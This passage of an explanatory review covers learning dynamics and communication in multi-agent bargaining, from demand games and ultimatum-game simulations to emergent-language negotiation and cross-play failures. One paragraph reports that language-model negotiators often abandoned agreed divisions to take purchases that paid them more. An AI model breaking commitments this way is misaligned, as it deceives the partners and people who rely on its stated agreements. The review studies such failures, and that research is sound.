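The average gain from demanding 60 instead of 40 is

60 × (1 − p) − 40 = 20 − 60p.

The gain from demanding 60 more often falls to zero at the threshold of 1/3. Suppose both agents start by demanding 60 with probability 0.2, so each has a gain of 8 points. A gradual learner might change its probability by a step size α times the gain. With α = 0.005, both move from 0.2 to 0.24. The gain is now only 5.6, so the next step is smaller. The gap to 1/3 shrinks by 30% with every update.

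Now suppose each agent instead switches immediately to the best reply to its partner's last policy. Both see a partner that demands 60 only 20% of the time, so both demand 60 and get nothing. Each then sees a partner that always demands 60, so both switch to 40, and then both switch back to 60.

| Update | Gradual learners' chance of demanding 60 | Jumping learners' chance of demanding 60 |
|---|---|---|
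| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0 |

From the first update on, the jumping learners alternate between 0 and 40 points and average 20 each, half of what each would get by always demanding 40. Each learner jumps to the best reply to its partner's last demand, but the partner jumps at the same time. If the learners took turns updating, the first would switch to 60, the second would reply with 40, and neither would have a reason to change again.

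The step size α determines whether gradual learners behave like jumping ones. Each update multiplies the distance from 1/3 by 1 − 60α. If α is below 1/60, the agents approach 1/3 smoothly. Between 1/60 and 1/30, they overshoot, but by less each time. Above 1/30, the swings grow. With α = 0.05, both agents go from 0.2 to 0.6, then to 0, then to 1, and then keep alternating between 0 and 1, just as the jumping learners do.

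Delay can produce swings even when the steps are small. Suppose α is again 0.005, but each agent responds to the policy its partner had ten updates earlier. Each agent keeps raising its demands long after its partner has become tough. Their probabilities of demanding 60 climb to 0.69, then drop to 0. A large replay buffer has a similar effect because it also makes an agent respond to its partner's past behavior.

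So far the two agents have been identical, but any difference between them grows. If one starts at 0.21 and the other at 0.19, with α = 0.005, every update still moves their average 30% closer to 1/3, and it also widens the gap between them by 30%. After 10 updates the agents are at 0.47 and 0.19, and after 17 one always demands 60 and the other always demands 40. Real programs estimate the gain from randomly sampled episodes, so two learners rarely stay equal for long. This may be why the two selfish negotiators that Sunder and colleagues trained together ended up with unequal scores.

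A difference in learning speed can also decide who gives in, but whether it favors the faster learner depends on where the agents start. If both start at 0.2 and one takes steps twice as large, the faster one gets above 1/3 first, and the slower one then does better to retreat. If both start at 0.6, they clash so often that both have reason to back down, and the faster one does so first and ends up with 40.

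The mixed equilibrium, where each agent demands 60 a third of the time, is therefore a poor prediction for learners like these, because even a slight asymmetry pushes them away from it. They keep mixing only if something else holds them near the middle, such as a training bonus for acting unpredictably. Suppose each update also moves an agent's probability 40% of the way towards one half. With α = 0.005, both agents then settle at a 0.43 probability of demanding 60, and small differences between them fade. Both demand 60 in 18% of rounds, and each averages about 37.6 points.

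### A responder that learns more slowly than the proposer

In the take-it-or-leave-it game, the two sides learn from unequal evidence. A responder can learn what it loses by refusing a small offer only if proposers make small offers, and proposers stop making them if responders refuse too often. If the proposer learns first, the responder's habit of refusing can persist because it no longer receives small offers to learn from.

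In the *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, the proposer offers the minimum and the responder accepts any offer. The responder's plan is a best reply to every possible offer, including those the proposer never makes. The game has many other equilibria. For example, the proposer may offer 9 units out of 40 while the responder refuses anything less. The proposer cannot gain by offering less, and the responder loses nothing by planning to refuse smaller offers because the proposer never makes them.

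Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, calculated where learning would lead. In their model, a large population of proposers and a large population of responders meet in pairs to divide 40 units. A proposer's strategy is its offer, and a responder's strategy is the smallest offer it will accept. A strategy with share x in its population changes at the rate

x × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff),

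so strategies that do better than average spread. A small fraction of each population, its *noise level*, picks strategies at random. All strategies start out equally common. The table gives the offer on which nearly all proposers settled.

| | Responder noise 0.1 | Responder noise 0.01 | Responder noise 0.001 | Responder noise 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer noise 0.1** | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
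| **Proposer noise 0.01** | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| **Proposer noise 0.001** | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| **Proposer noise 0.0001** | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

When both sides were equally noisy, the responder received 7 units, or about 18% of the total. When proposers were a hundred times noisier than responders, the offer fell to the minimum of 1. Noisy proposers keep making low offers by accident, and responders learn to accept them because they get less by refusing. Noise in the responders has the opposite effect, since accidental refusals make low offers unprofitable. The outcome depends much more on the ratio of the two noise levels than on their size.

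Learning speed enters in the same way, as Gale and colleagues show with a smaller game. The proposer can make a high offer, which gives both sides 2, or a low offer, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts. Let x be the share of proposers who offer high and y the share of responders who would accept a low offer. Without noise, y grows at the rate y(1 − y)(1 − x). If 99% of proposers offer high, the responders learn to accept low offers at only a hundredth of the speed they would if every offer were low. High offers can survive small amounts of noise if

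(responder noise × proposer learning speed) ÷ (proposer noise × responder learning speed)

is greater than 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. With equal noise, the responders must therefore learn almost six times more slowly than the proposers. Then an outcome exists in which nearly every offer is high and between 41% and 50% of responders would refuse a low one. Whether the populations reach it depends on where they start. The responders profit here from being slow, much as Schelling's house buyer profits from being unable to pay more.

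How much we can conclude from these results depends on what the noisy agents do. In the small game, noisy responders refuse half of all low offers, which is enough to make a low offer unprofitable. If a successful low offer gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, it would be worth making despite those refusals, and the populations would always end at the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, conclude that Gale and colleagues' results come mainly from bias in the random strategies. It is worth checking learning agents for the same problem, because a program that explores by accepting or refusing at random has a similar bias. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* also cautions against treating the two-offer game as a stand-in for the full game without working out how they relate.

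The results also require gradual learning. If responders always switched immediately to their best reply, even one low offer in a million would give all of them a reason to accept low offers, and the high-offer outcome would collapse.

In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, Roth and Erev (1995) studied individual learners with a rule much closer to reinforcement learning. An agent keeps a number, called a propensity, for each strategy and plays that strategy with probability proportional to the number. When a strategy earns a payoff, the agent adds the payoff to that strategy's propensity. The agent learns only from its own payoffs, so it is an independent learner. In their simplified ultimatum game, the proposer demands between 1 and 9 units out of 10 for itself, and the responder sets the largest demand it will accept.

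At the start, the proposer has a strong incentive to moderate its demands, but the responder has hardly any incentive to become more accepting. If the responder's limit is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 9, a demand of 9 succeeds one time in nine and earns the proposer 1 unit on average, while a demand of 5 succeeds five times in nine and earns 2.8. If the demands are equally random, the responder earns 5 units on average by accepting everything and 4.9 by refusing only demands of 9. Its incentive to become more accepting is even weaker once the proposer has stopped demanding 9.

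Roth and Erev ran several versions of the rule from random starting points. In one version, the program permanently dropped any strategy whose probability fell below 1%. After 100,000 rounds, 9 was the most common demand in only 5 runs out of 100, while 6 was the most common in 23. One of these proposers ended up always demanding 7. Its partner would have accepted 8, but the proposer had dropped that demand and could no longer try it.

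In another version, agents kept trying strategies close to successful ones and gradually forgot old payoffs. After 100,000 rounds, the most common demand was 8 in 80 of the 100 runs. In all five runs that continued to a million rounds, the proposer reached 9, so these responders did eventually learn to accept almost anything. The two versions looked much the same for the first several thousand rounds, so an experimenter who stopped there could mistake a temporary split for a final one.

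The same rules quickly reached the extreme outcome in a market game, where several buyers compete for one object and the highest bidder wins. A buyer that bids too little immediately loses to another buyer, so it gets steady evidence that it should bid more. Roth and Erev wanted to explain how people behave, and their simulations also reproduced much of how ultimatum demands diverged between experiments in four countries. The results may not carry over exactly to neural networks, because a network can generalise from one offer to similar ones. A responder that learns to accept 3 units may start accepting 2 before it has ever been offered 2.

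### Ways of coping with a changing partner

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sorted the methods available by 2017 into five groups, by how an agent deals with changes in the other's behaviour. The simplest methods *ignore* them. These include ordinary Q-learning and fictitious play, an algorithm from 1951 in which an agent counts its partner's past actions and plays the best reply to their frequencies. Counting smooths out the partner's behaviour but doesn't prevent clashes. In the 40/60 game, two identical fictitious players have identical counts, so they always make the same demand. Both demand 60 when the recorded frequency of 60s is below 1/3, and 40 when it is above. Over time each demands 60 a third of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but always in the same rounds as its partner. Each therefore averages 26.7 points instead of the 40 expected in that equilibrium.

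Methods in the second group *forget* by giving more weight to recent observations or adjusting the learning rate as the partner changes. One example is WoLF-PHC, a variant of Q-learning designed so that two copies of it would settle on stable policies. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that it loses its convergence guarantees if the partner uses a different method. This is a serious limitation for a negotiator that will face another company's system.

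The third group *targets* a particular kind of partner. Minimax-Q is designed for a partner that tries to minimise the agent's reward. In the 40/60 game, a Minimax-Q agent would always demand 40, the only demand with a guaranteed payoff, and a learning partner would soon discover that it can take 60. Two Minimax-Q agents would leave 20 points unclaimed every round.

The last two groups represent the partner explicitly. Some agents *learn a model* of how the partner behaves, work out a good reply, and revise the model when they detect a change. This works best if the partner switches only occasionally between a few stable strategies. Other agents use *theory of mind* and assume that the partner is also modelling them. They start from a simple assumed strategy, compute the best reply to it, then the best reply to that reply, and so on. In the 40/60 game this reasoning never settles, because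 the best reply to 40 is 60 and the best reply to 60 is 40. Two agents that stop at the same step make the same demand. Agents that use opponent shaping also consider how their own behaviour changes what the partner learns.

### Learning a model of the partner in the Nash demand game

Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2022) tested what a player can achieve by modelling its partner in *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*. Two simulated players had 10 Czech crowns to divide in each of 60 rounds. Each demanded a whole number of crowns between 1 and 9, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 10. Before every round, each player saw both demands from the previous round and planned ten rounds ahead.

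Most of the players were not purely selfish. A player's reward was

(1 − ω) × its own money − ω × the gap between the combined demands and 10.

A player's reward depended only on money when its weight ω was 0, and only on making the demands add up to exactly 10 when ω was 1. Guy and colleagues tried eleven weights for each player and averaged over the combinations.

| What the players knew about each other | Average agreement | Lowest agreement | Average money per player |
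|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed assumption that all reactions are equally likely | 76.6% | 67% | 219 |
| Model learned during the game | 92.2% | 52% | 267 |
| Model learned during the game and 30 practice rounds | 97.5% | 52% | 282 |

An even split in every round would have given each player 300 crowns. The first row shows players that optimised without learning. They agreed in every round if both weights were at least 0.5. If the eleven weights were evenly spaced, that covers 36 of the 121 combinations, and the reported average of 77% implies that the other pairs agreed in about two thirds of rounds on average.

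Learning a model helped most when the weights were low and the players were closest to being selfish. A player that could predict its partner's next demand could choose a compatible one, and it profited from doing so even if it cared only about money. Guy and colleagues report that, with practice rounds, even players with low weights made compatible demands almost all the time.

The lowest agreement rate nevertheless fell from 67% to 52%, so some pairs did worse when they learned. One possible reason is that each player modeled its partner's way of reacting as fixed while the partner was revising its own model. The experiment does not isolate that cause.

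It also included a partner that followed a fixed, somewhat random rule based on how people bargain. A player that learned to predict this partner reached agreement in only 66% of rounds on average, compared with 92% for two learners. A partner that changes is harder to predict, but it can also adapt to the other player, which a partner with a fixed rule cannot do. These players calculated their plans from an explicit model and had only nine possible demands, so we can't tell from these results how well neural networks would do with the same idea.

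### Separating non-stationarity from over-claiming

Non-stationarity can arise even when agents have the same goal. Suppose two agents each choose the left or the right door, and each gets 1 point only if they choose the same one. If they start at different doors and both switch at the same time to the best reply to the other's last choice, they swap sides forever and never meet. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues accordingly use the word "opponent" for any other agent, including a cooperative one. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues compare the failure in their electricity markets to one that researchers had already described among agents with a shared goal.

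Agents can over-claim even when their partner does not learn. Chang's networks learned to hold out against opponents that followed fixed rules. A buyer in the sealed-bid game offers less than the item is worth to it, even when it knows exactly how sellers behave on average.

Researchers can separate the two causes by freezing one agent and continuing to train the other. In the door game, this solves the problem, because the agent that is still learning goes to the door where its partner is waiting. In the 40/60 game, it solves only part of the problem. If the frozen partner demands 60 with probability 0.2, the other agent faces a stationary environment and can learn its best reply, which is to demand 60 every time. It then averages 48 points, but the two still fail to agree in one round out of five.

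## Do the agents agree once they can make offers or talk?

In the 40/60 game, each agent has to guess what its partner will demand. Agents that can exchange offers or messages first have more information. Cao and colleagues tested whether this helps selfish independent learners in their game, where two agents divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. The agents learned to compromise when they could see each other's binding proposals, but when they could only send messages, one agent or the other took everything.

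### A division game with four channels

For every game, the program draws a new pool of items and new private values, with each item worth 0 to 10 points to an agent. The agents take turns, starting with agent A, and each proposal states how many of each item the proposer would keep. If the partner accepts, the partner gets the rest, unless the proposer asked for more items than the pool contains, in which case both get zero.

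Cao and colleagues compared four conditions, in which agents could see each other's proposals, exchange cheap talk, do both, or do neither. A proposal binds the agent that makes it. Cheap talk consists of strings of up to six symbols from an alphabet of 11, and the symbols have no meaning when training starts. Sending them doesn't reduce an agent's reward, and the partner can neither verify them nor hold the sender to them. When agents can't see each other's proposals, they still make them, and an accepted proposal still fixes the division, so an agent that accepts doesn't know what it will get.

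Each agent had its own network and trained with REINFORCE on 500,000 batches of 128 games. Selfish agents were rewarded with their own points, and prosocial agents with the sum of both agents' points. Cao and colleagues repeated the training from 20 random starting points. The table gives the range of the middle half of the results, with joint reward as a share of the maximum.

| Channel | Two selfish agents | Two prosocial agents |
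|---|---|---|
| Visible proposals | 0.81–0.95 | 0.89–1.00 |
| Cheap talk | 0.61–0.94 | 1.00–1.00 |
| Both | 0.81–0.95 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Neither | 0.62–0.97 | 0.93–1.00 |

Selfish pairs averaged 0.87 with both offers and cheap talk, 0.75 with cheap talk alone and 0.77 with neither. Prosocial pairs averaged 0.99 with cheap talk and 0.95 with neither.

### Compromise through binding proposals

When the selfish agents could see each other's proposals, each got a little over half of what the whole pool was worth to it. Both had asked for more at first. As a fraction of the pool's value to each agent, the final reward was 0.24 below the value of the first proposal for agent A and 0.18 below for agent B.

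In one game, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. A pepper was worth 8 points to each agent, a cherry 7 to A and 3 to B, and the strawberry 1 to A and 2 to B. A first asked for three peppers, four cherries and four strawberries, even though there was only one strawberry. B asked for four peppers and two cherries, A then asked for three peppers and four cherries, and B finally asked for four peppers and one cherry. That division gives B 35 points and leaves A with items worth 37, for a total of 72 out of a possible 77. Most of the cherries went to A, which valued them more, although neither agent knew the other's values.

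These results depend on the random time limit, which stops A from waiting for its last turn to make a lopsided offer. Under the random limit, selfish pairs with both channels used 3.4 turns on average and had a joint reward of 0.87. Under a fixed limit of ten turns, they used all ten, and their joint reward fell to 0.76.

### One side takes everything

Cao and colleagues report that the agents were making deals, but lopsided ones, with each agent at times taking all the items and the roles switching at random. A calculation from the rules of the game suggests that such deals, rather than a breakdown in a quarter of negotiations, explain the score of 0.75 with cheap talk. An item is worth 5 points on average to any one agent, and the higher of the two agents' values averages 6.8. If one agent takes the whole pool, the pair therefore gets about 73% of the maximum. If that agent leaves only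 the items that are worthless to it, the pair gets about 80%. The scores of 0.75 and 0.77 both lie in this range.

Hidden proposals make this outcome likely. An agent that can't see proposals can't refuse only the greedy ones, so the proposer loses nothing by claiming the whole pool. A plausible explanation for the switching, which Cao and colleagues did not test, is that an agent whose partner takes everything gets zero whether it accepts or refuses, so it has no incentive to keep accepting.

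Unlike cheap talk, proposals bind the sender and let the partner see the deal before accepting it. Adding cheap talk to visible proposals made no clear difference to selfish pairs, so the proposals account for the compromise. But the experiment does not separate the effect of binding the sender from the effect of showing the partner the deal.

With a fixed limit of ten turns and no channel, selfish pairs scored only 0.23. A random division would score about 0.73, so most of those games probably ended without a valid deal.

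### Testing whether messages carry information

Prosocial pairs used the same symbols to reach nearly perfect divisions. In one game, agent A valued a pepper at 1, a cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 9, while agent B valued them at 7, 0 and 10. A first proposed to keep the cherries and the strawberry. After a message from B, A proposed to keep only the cherries, although it could not see B's proposal. A selfish agent would have had no reason to give up the strawberry, but A's loss of 9 points let B gain 10, which raised the total they were both trying to maximise.

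To find out what the messages contained, Cao and colleagues trained separate networks, called *probes*, that took the messages and the item pool as input and predicted what the agents had kept hidden. If a probe predicts hidden values better than chance, the messages must carry information about them.

| What the probe predicts | Selfish pairs | Prosocial pairs | Without messages or pool |
|---|---|---|---|
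| A's values | 21% | 26% | 20% |
| B's values | 25% | 81% | 20% |
| The accepted proposal | 94% | 80% | 17% |

In prosocial pairs, B's messages revealed its values, while A's revealed little. B reported what it wanted, and A worked out the division. In selfish pairs, most messages repeated a single symbol, and the probe could recover almost nothing about either agent's values. It predicted the accepted proposal in 94% of cases, but it did just as well from the item pool alone, because the agents asked for everything in the pool.

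A successful probe doesn't prove that the partner uses the information. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) therefore distinguishes signalling, where messages reflect what the sender knows or does, from listening, where they change what the receiver does. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents with partly conflicting interests to exchange free messages before acting. In one case the messages predicted the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. For Cao and colleagues' prosocial pairs, the high joint reward suggests that A did listen. The selfish pairs' messages contained almost no information for a partner to use.

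### Selfish agents in a mixed community

In a third experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent against a community of ten, in which either one or five members were prosocial and the rest selfish. Each batch of games paired the agent with a random member, and both then updated their policies. In some runs, the agent could read each member's name tag. The table shows the reward a selfish agent gets when it moves first against prosocial members, as a share of the whole pool's value to that agent.

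| Channel | One prosocial member, no tags | One prosocial member, tags | Five prosocial members, no tags | Five prosocial members, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible proposals | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Cheap talk | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The selfish agent took nearly everything from prosocial partners in most conditions. A prosocial agent's reward includes its partner's points, so it still gets a good reward from a deal that leaves it with no points of its own, but gets none if bargaining breaks down. Its threat to refuse is therefore weak.

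Name tags helped most when the agents could see proposals. An agent that can't tell its partners apart has to bargain the same way with all of them, and selfish partners punish excessive demands. With tags, it can moderate its demands towards selfish partners and still take everything from prosocial ones. Cao and colleagues found that the agent's internal representations of partners with the same reward scheme clustered together, so it had learned to tell the two kinds apart from how they bargained.

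A prosocial agent in the same position scored between 0.90 and 0.98 of the maximum joint reward. The community developed a useful language in only one condition, with five prosocial members, cheap talk and no tags. Even there, members differed in how they used the symbols with the same partner.

### Why messages lose their meaning as interests diverge

Suppose A could tell B, in words they both understood, how much it values strawberries. If B gave up more strawberries whenever A named a high value, a selfish A would always name a high value. B would then learn nothing from the statement and would do best to ignore it. A prosocial A has no reason to exaggerate, because moving strawberries to the agent that values them less would lower A's own reward.

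Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that how much information a message can carry depends on how far the parties' interests diverge. In a simple version of their model, a sender sees a number between 0 and 100, with every number equally likely, and sends a message to a receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver wants to match the number the sender saw, while the sender wants the receiver to pick a number 10 higher than that.

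The sender can't be trusted to report the exact number, because it would add 10, a receiver who expected this would subtract 10, and the sender would then add more. A vaguer report can be truthful. Suppose the sender says only whether the number is below or above 30, and the receiver picks the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. A sender who sees exactly 30 would like a pick of 40, which is 25 away from both. The sender therefore prefers 15 when the number is below 30 and 65 when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

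If the sender wants the pick to be 5 higher, its message can distinguish three ranges, with borders near 13 and 47. If it wants the pick to be 25 or more higher, no message can be informative, because a sender with any number would claim to have a high one. Whatever the size of the conflict, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender talks at random and the receiver ignores it. Networks whose symbols start without meaning begin close to that equilibrium, so they may fail to communicate even when an informative equilibrium exists.

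Cao and colleagues used this theory to explain why their selfish agents failed. They took it to rule out communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. Some communication is still possible below that amount, though, and two agents with different values in the division game still share many interests.

Cheap talk can also help when agents have no private information to share. In the 40/60 game, both agents could announce heads or tails at random and at the same time. If the announcements match, A demands 60 and B demands 40, and otherwise they reverse the demands. Neither agent can improve its odds of getting 60 by choosing its announcement, and neither gains by changing its demand after the announcements. Each averages 50 points, compared with 40 in the mixed equilibrium, even though the messages are not binding.

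### Communication between partly competing agents

Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of research on emergent communication, also treats cooperation as crucial for communication to arise. Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) tested the claim in *Emergent Communication under Competition* by varying the amount of conflict in a game like Crawford and Sobel's.

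In their version, the sender and the receiver each have a target on a circle, and the receiver's target lies a fixed angle away from the sender's. The sender sees its own target and sends one symbol. The receiver then picks a point, and each agent's loss is the angle in degrees between that point and its own target. Without communication, each would lose 90 on average. The angle between the targets sets the level of conflict. At 0 degrees the agents want the same point, and at 180 degrees any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

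Agents trained on their own losses did learn to communicate at the angles in between. They exchanged less information as the angle grew, and almost none at 120 degrees, in line with the theory. Noukhovitch and colleagues searched over many training settings for each angle and reported the best result, so the experiment shows that selfish agents can learn to communicate but doesn't show that they usually do.

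Noukhovitch and colleagues also found that two agents can have a good joint score even when one exploits the other. When the sender's message was a continuous number rather than a symbol, the receiver often learned to read the sender's target from it and picked its own favourite point. With targets 120 degrees apart, the receiver's loss is then 0 and the sender's is 120. A point halfway between would give each a loss of 60, for the same total. They therefore count information transfer as communication only if both agents benefit. To choose between training settings, they propose summing the squared losses, which favours the even outcome.

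Noukhovitch and colleagues then rebuilt the division game with advice from Cao and colleagues, whose code was not public. With visible proposals, the selfish agents again reached fairly even divisions. With cheap talk alone, the results differed from the original because agent A took nearly everything, as it did with no channel. Drawing the time limit at random did not remove its advantage.

To test whether the agents' only problem was learning a language, the researchers made communication easy by letting each agent show or hide its actual proposal for each type of item. B learned to show its proposals, while A learned to hide all of its own. A had nothing to gain from showing them, because it took most of the pool when B couldn't see what it was accepting.

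A small rule change removed that advantage by allowing a deal only when one agent repeated the other's last proposal, as in the contract game of Sunder and colleagues. B could no longer accept a division blindly. Both agents did badly without a channel and better with cheap talk. Training remained unstable and the total reward was low, but the agents were still selfish and used a standard learning algorithm. Agents therefore do not need a shared reward to communicate, though both must stand to gain from communicating.

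### Language models that already share a language

Language models already have a language to bargain in. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of models buy resources from a shared pool over four rounds. Each model has three private projects, which need different resources and earn different rewards. In each round, each model can send up to five messages before buying. The models then choose their purchases independently, and if their combined demand for any resource exceeds the supply, both get nothing for that round. Each model is instructed to maximise its own total reward.

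Yao and colleagues varied how much the models' goals conflicted. In the most competitive condition, the most two models could earn together was about half the sum of what each could earn alone. For example, if each model could earn 20 points with the pool to itself, the two could earn only about 20 between them. The table compares results for two copies of the same model playing together, with and without messages, averaged over Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. *Joint efficiency* is the pair's reward as a share of the best possible total.

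| Conflict | Joint efficiency without talk | Joint efficiency with talk | Rounds within supply without talk | Rounds within supply with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| Medium | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

The comparison without talk used only 32 rounds for each model in each setting, but the difference was large for all three models. Talk helped even when the models' goals were fully compatible, because there could be several good plans and the models had to choose the same one.

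This result is compatible with the failure of cheap talk in Cao and colleagues' experiment. The language models already knew English, whereas the small networks had to give meaning to arbitrary symbols while learning to bargain. The incentive to talk also differed. In the division game without a channel, one agent could take everything while the other accepted, so the winner had little reason to talk. In the resource game, silent models with conflicting goals exceeded the supply in almost four rounds out of five, and both got nothing. Both models therefore had a reason to talk, as the agents did after Noukhovitch and colleagues changed the rules.

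The two studies also differ in how the agents became selfish. The networks learned over millions of games which behaviour earned the most reward against each other, while the models were instructed to be selfish. The resource game lasted four rounds, and each model saw what the other had bought. Cao and colleagues had suggested that repetition might make cheap talk more credible, because an agent could punish a partner that lied. Because of these differences, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from a shared language.

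### Breakdowns that talk does not prevent

Even with messages, the models exceeded the supply in 15.7% of the 2,880 rounds in the main experiment, and in 24.7% of the most competitive ones. Many of these breakdowns followed an apparent agreement. Yao and colleagues used a second language model to label the transcripts, and according to its labels, at least one agent had abandoned a stated commitment in 41.7% of these breakdowns. The labels for this behaviour agreed moderately well with human judgments on a sample of 40 rounds. In some cases, an agent proposed a division and then calculated its purchases without reference to it. In others, it switched to a purchase that would earn it more.

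Other pairs settled for less than they could have had. Pairs that stayed within the supply but missed the best total made exactly the same purchases 29% of the time when they replayed the scenario. In 12.5% of rounds, the models asked for equal amounts of a resource, and about half of those rounds fell short of the best joint reward. An equal split is easy to agree on, but it doesn't account for the models' different needs. The models hardly ever took turns being better off, although that would have been a natural way to share the gains when their interests conflicted.

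Pairs of different models often avoided clashes better than two copies of one model. In the competitive condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together exceeded the supply in 10.6% of rounds, compared with 30.0% for two copies of Claude and 22.7% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help when interests conflict. Identical learners in the 40/60 game have a similar problem, because two agents that reason alike tend to make the same demand.

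Missing information explains only part of the remaining loss. When Yao and colleagues showed one pair of models, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, both sides' projects before the talks, efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, and wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%. But the pair found the best joint plan no more often, and the rate of abandoned commitments barely fell, from 14.8% to 13.8%. The models also became twice as likely to repeat a poor division.

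Yao and colleagues argue that the models struggle to form a joint plan and keep to it. They rule out weak reasoning as the cause because every model could find the best joint plan on its own when it had full information. But finding that plan doesn't give a selfish agent a reason to follow it. When interests conflict, the best total may require one model to accept less, and a model that refuses may be following its instructions. Yao and colleagues leave it to future work to separate such deliberate defection from cases where a model has lost track of an agreement.

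## Why do agents trained apart fail when they meet?

In the 40/60 game, two pairs of agents that each share all 100 points in self-play can lose most of them when they swap partners, because each pair learned a different agreement in training. Game theorists call the choice among several equilibria *equilibrium selection*. It is harder in bargaining because the parties prefer different equilibria, and even people who want to be fair can disagree about which is best.

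### Different fair answers to one game

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working paper by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, uses a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two players each choose a concert, and they get points only if they choose the same one.

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
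| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Meeting at Bach and meeting at Stravinsky are both Pareto-optimal equilibria, but player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky. The players could also choose between them by tossing a coin that both can see, which would give player 1 an average of 3 points and player 2 an average of 1.5. Common welfare functions rank these three plans differently.

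| Welfare function | Always Bach | Always Stravinsky | Shared coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Gain of the worst-off player | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Product of gains (Nash) | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

A fair coin toss is the best mixture by Nash's rule. If the players go to Bach with probability x, they average 2 + 2x and 2 − x points, and the product, 4 + 2x − 2x², peaks at x = 1/2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get, gives the same result, since the coin toss gives each player 75% of its maximum of 4 or 2 points.

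No single rule has every property that people find appealing, so reasonable designers may choose different ones. The sum depends on the units in which each player counts its points. If player 2 counted in units a third as large, the two deals would be worth (4, 3) and (2, 6), and the sum would favour Stravinsky even though neither player's preferences had changed. The Nash product does not depend on units, but it can leave a player worse off when the payoffs on offer rise, which the worst-off rule never does.

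Stastny and colleagues call it *normative disagreement* when agents trained apart follow incompatible welfare functions. In this game, if player 1 maximises the sum of the payoffs and player 2 helps the worse-off player, player 1 chooses Bach, player 2 chooses Stravinsky, and both get nothing.

Symmetric games leave less room for such disagreement. In a symmetric game, whenever the players can reach payoffs of (a, b), they can also reach (b, a), as in the 40/60 game. The two complete divisions in that game have the same sum, smallest gain and product. Under every impartial welfare function, meaning one that ignores which player is which, agents that can toss a shared coin should use it to choose between the two. But agents trained apart may lack a shared coin, or may never have learned to use one. Stastny and colleagues expect unmodified LOLA, one of the methods they tested, to fail in a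 symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky too.

### Cooperative agents that clash in cross-play

Stastny and colleagues compared four games. Two of them, the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, are social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Together they do best if each collects only coins of its own colour.

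The other two games are asymmetric bargaining problems. One is the Bach or Stravinsky game above, repeated many times. The other is a new version of the Coin Game in which a Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin appear at once. The players must step on the Cooperation coin together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can collect the Disagreement coin. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the largest total payoff, but one player gains more from it. Under a rule that also takes equality into account, the other player can sometimes take its Disagreement coin.

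Stastny and colleagues trained some agents with LOLA, which takes account of how the partner learns, and others with approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. The amTFT method first trains a pair of cooperative policies to maximise a chosen welfare function, and a punishment policy to minimise the partner's reward. During play, the agent switches to punishment if the partner got more reward by deviating from the cooperative policy than it would have by following it. The researchers trained some amTFT agents on the sum of rewards and others on an inequity-averse welfare function, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards.

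The games have different payoffs, so the researchers converted each result into a normalised score:

max over w of [w(result) − w(disagreement)] ÷ [best possible w − w(disagreement)].

Here w stands for each welfare function used in the experiment. In Bach or Stravinsky, a pair that always meets at Bach scores 1 because that maximises the sum of the players' payoffs. A pair that always meets at Stravinsky also scores 1, because that is best under the inequity-averse function. If the players never meet, they score 0. A pair therefore scores badly only if its result is poor under every welfare function.

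In the two social dilemmas, agents from different runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, pairs with the same welfare function did slightly worse than in self-play, and pairs with different welfare functions did much worse. The working paper gives average payoffs for Bach or Stravinsky from 40 training runs for each kind of agent.

| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
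| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| amTFT, both on the sum, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| amTFT, both on the sum, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
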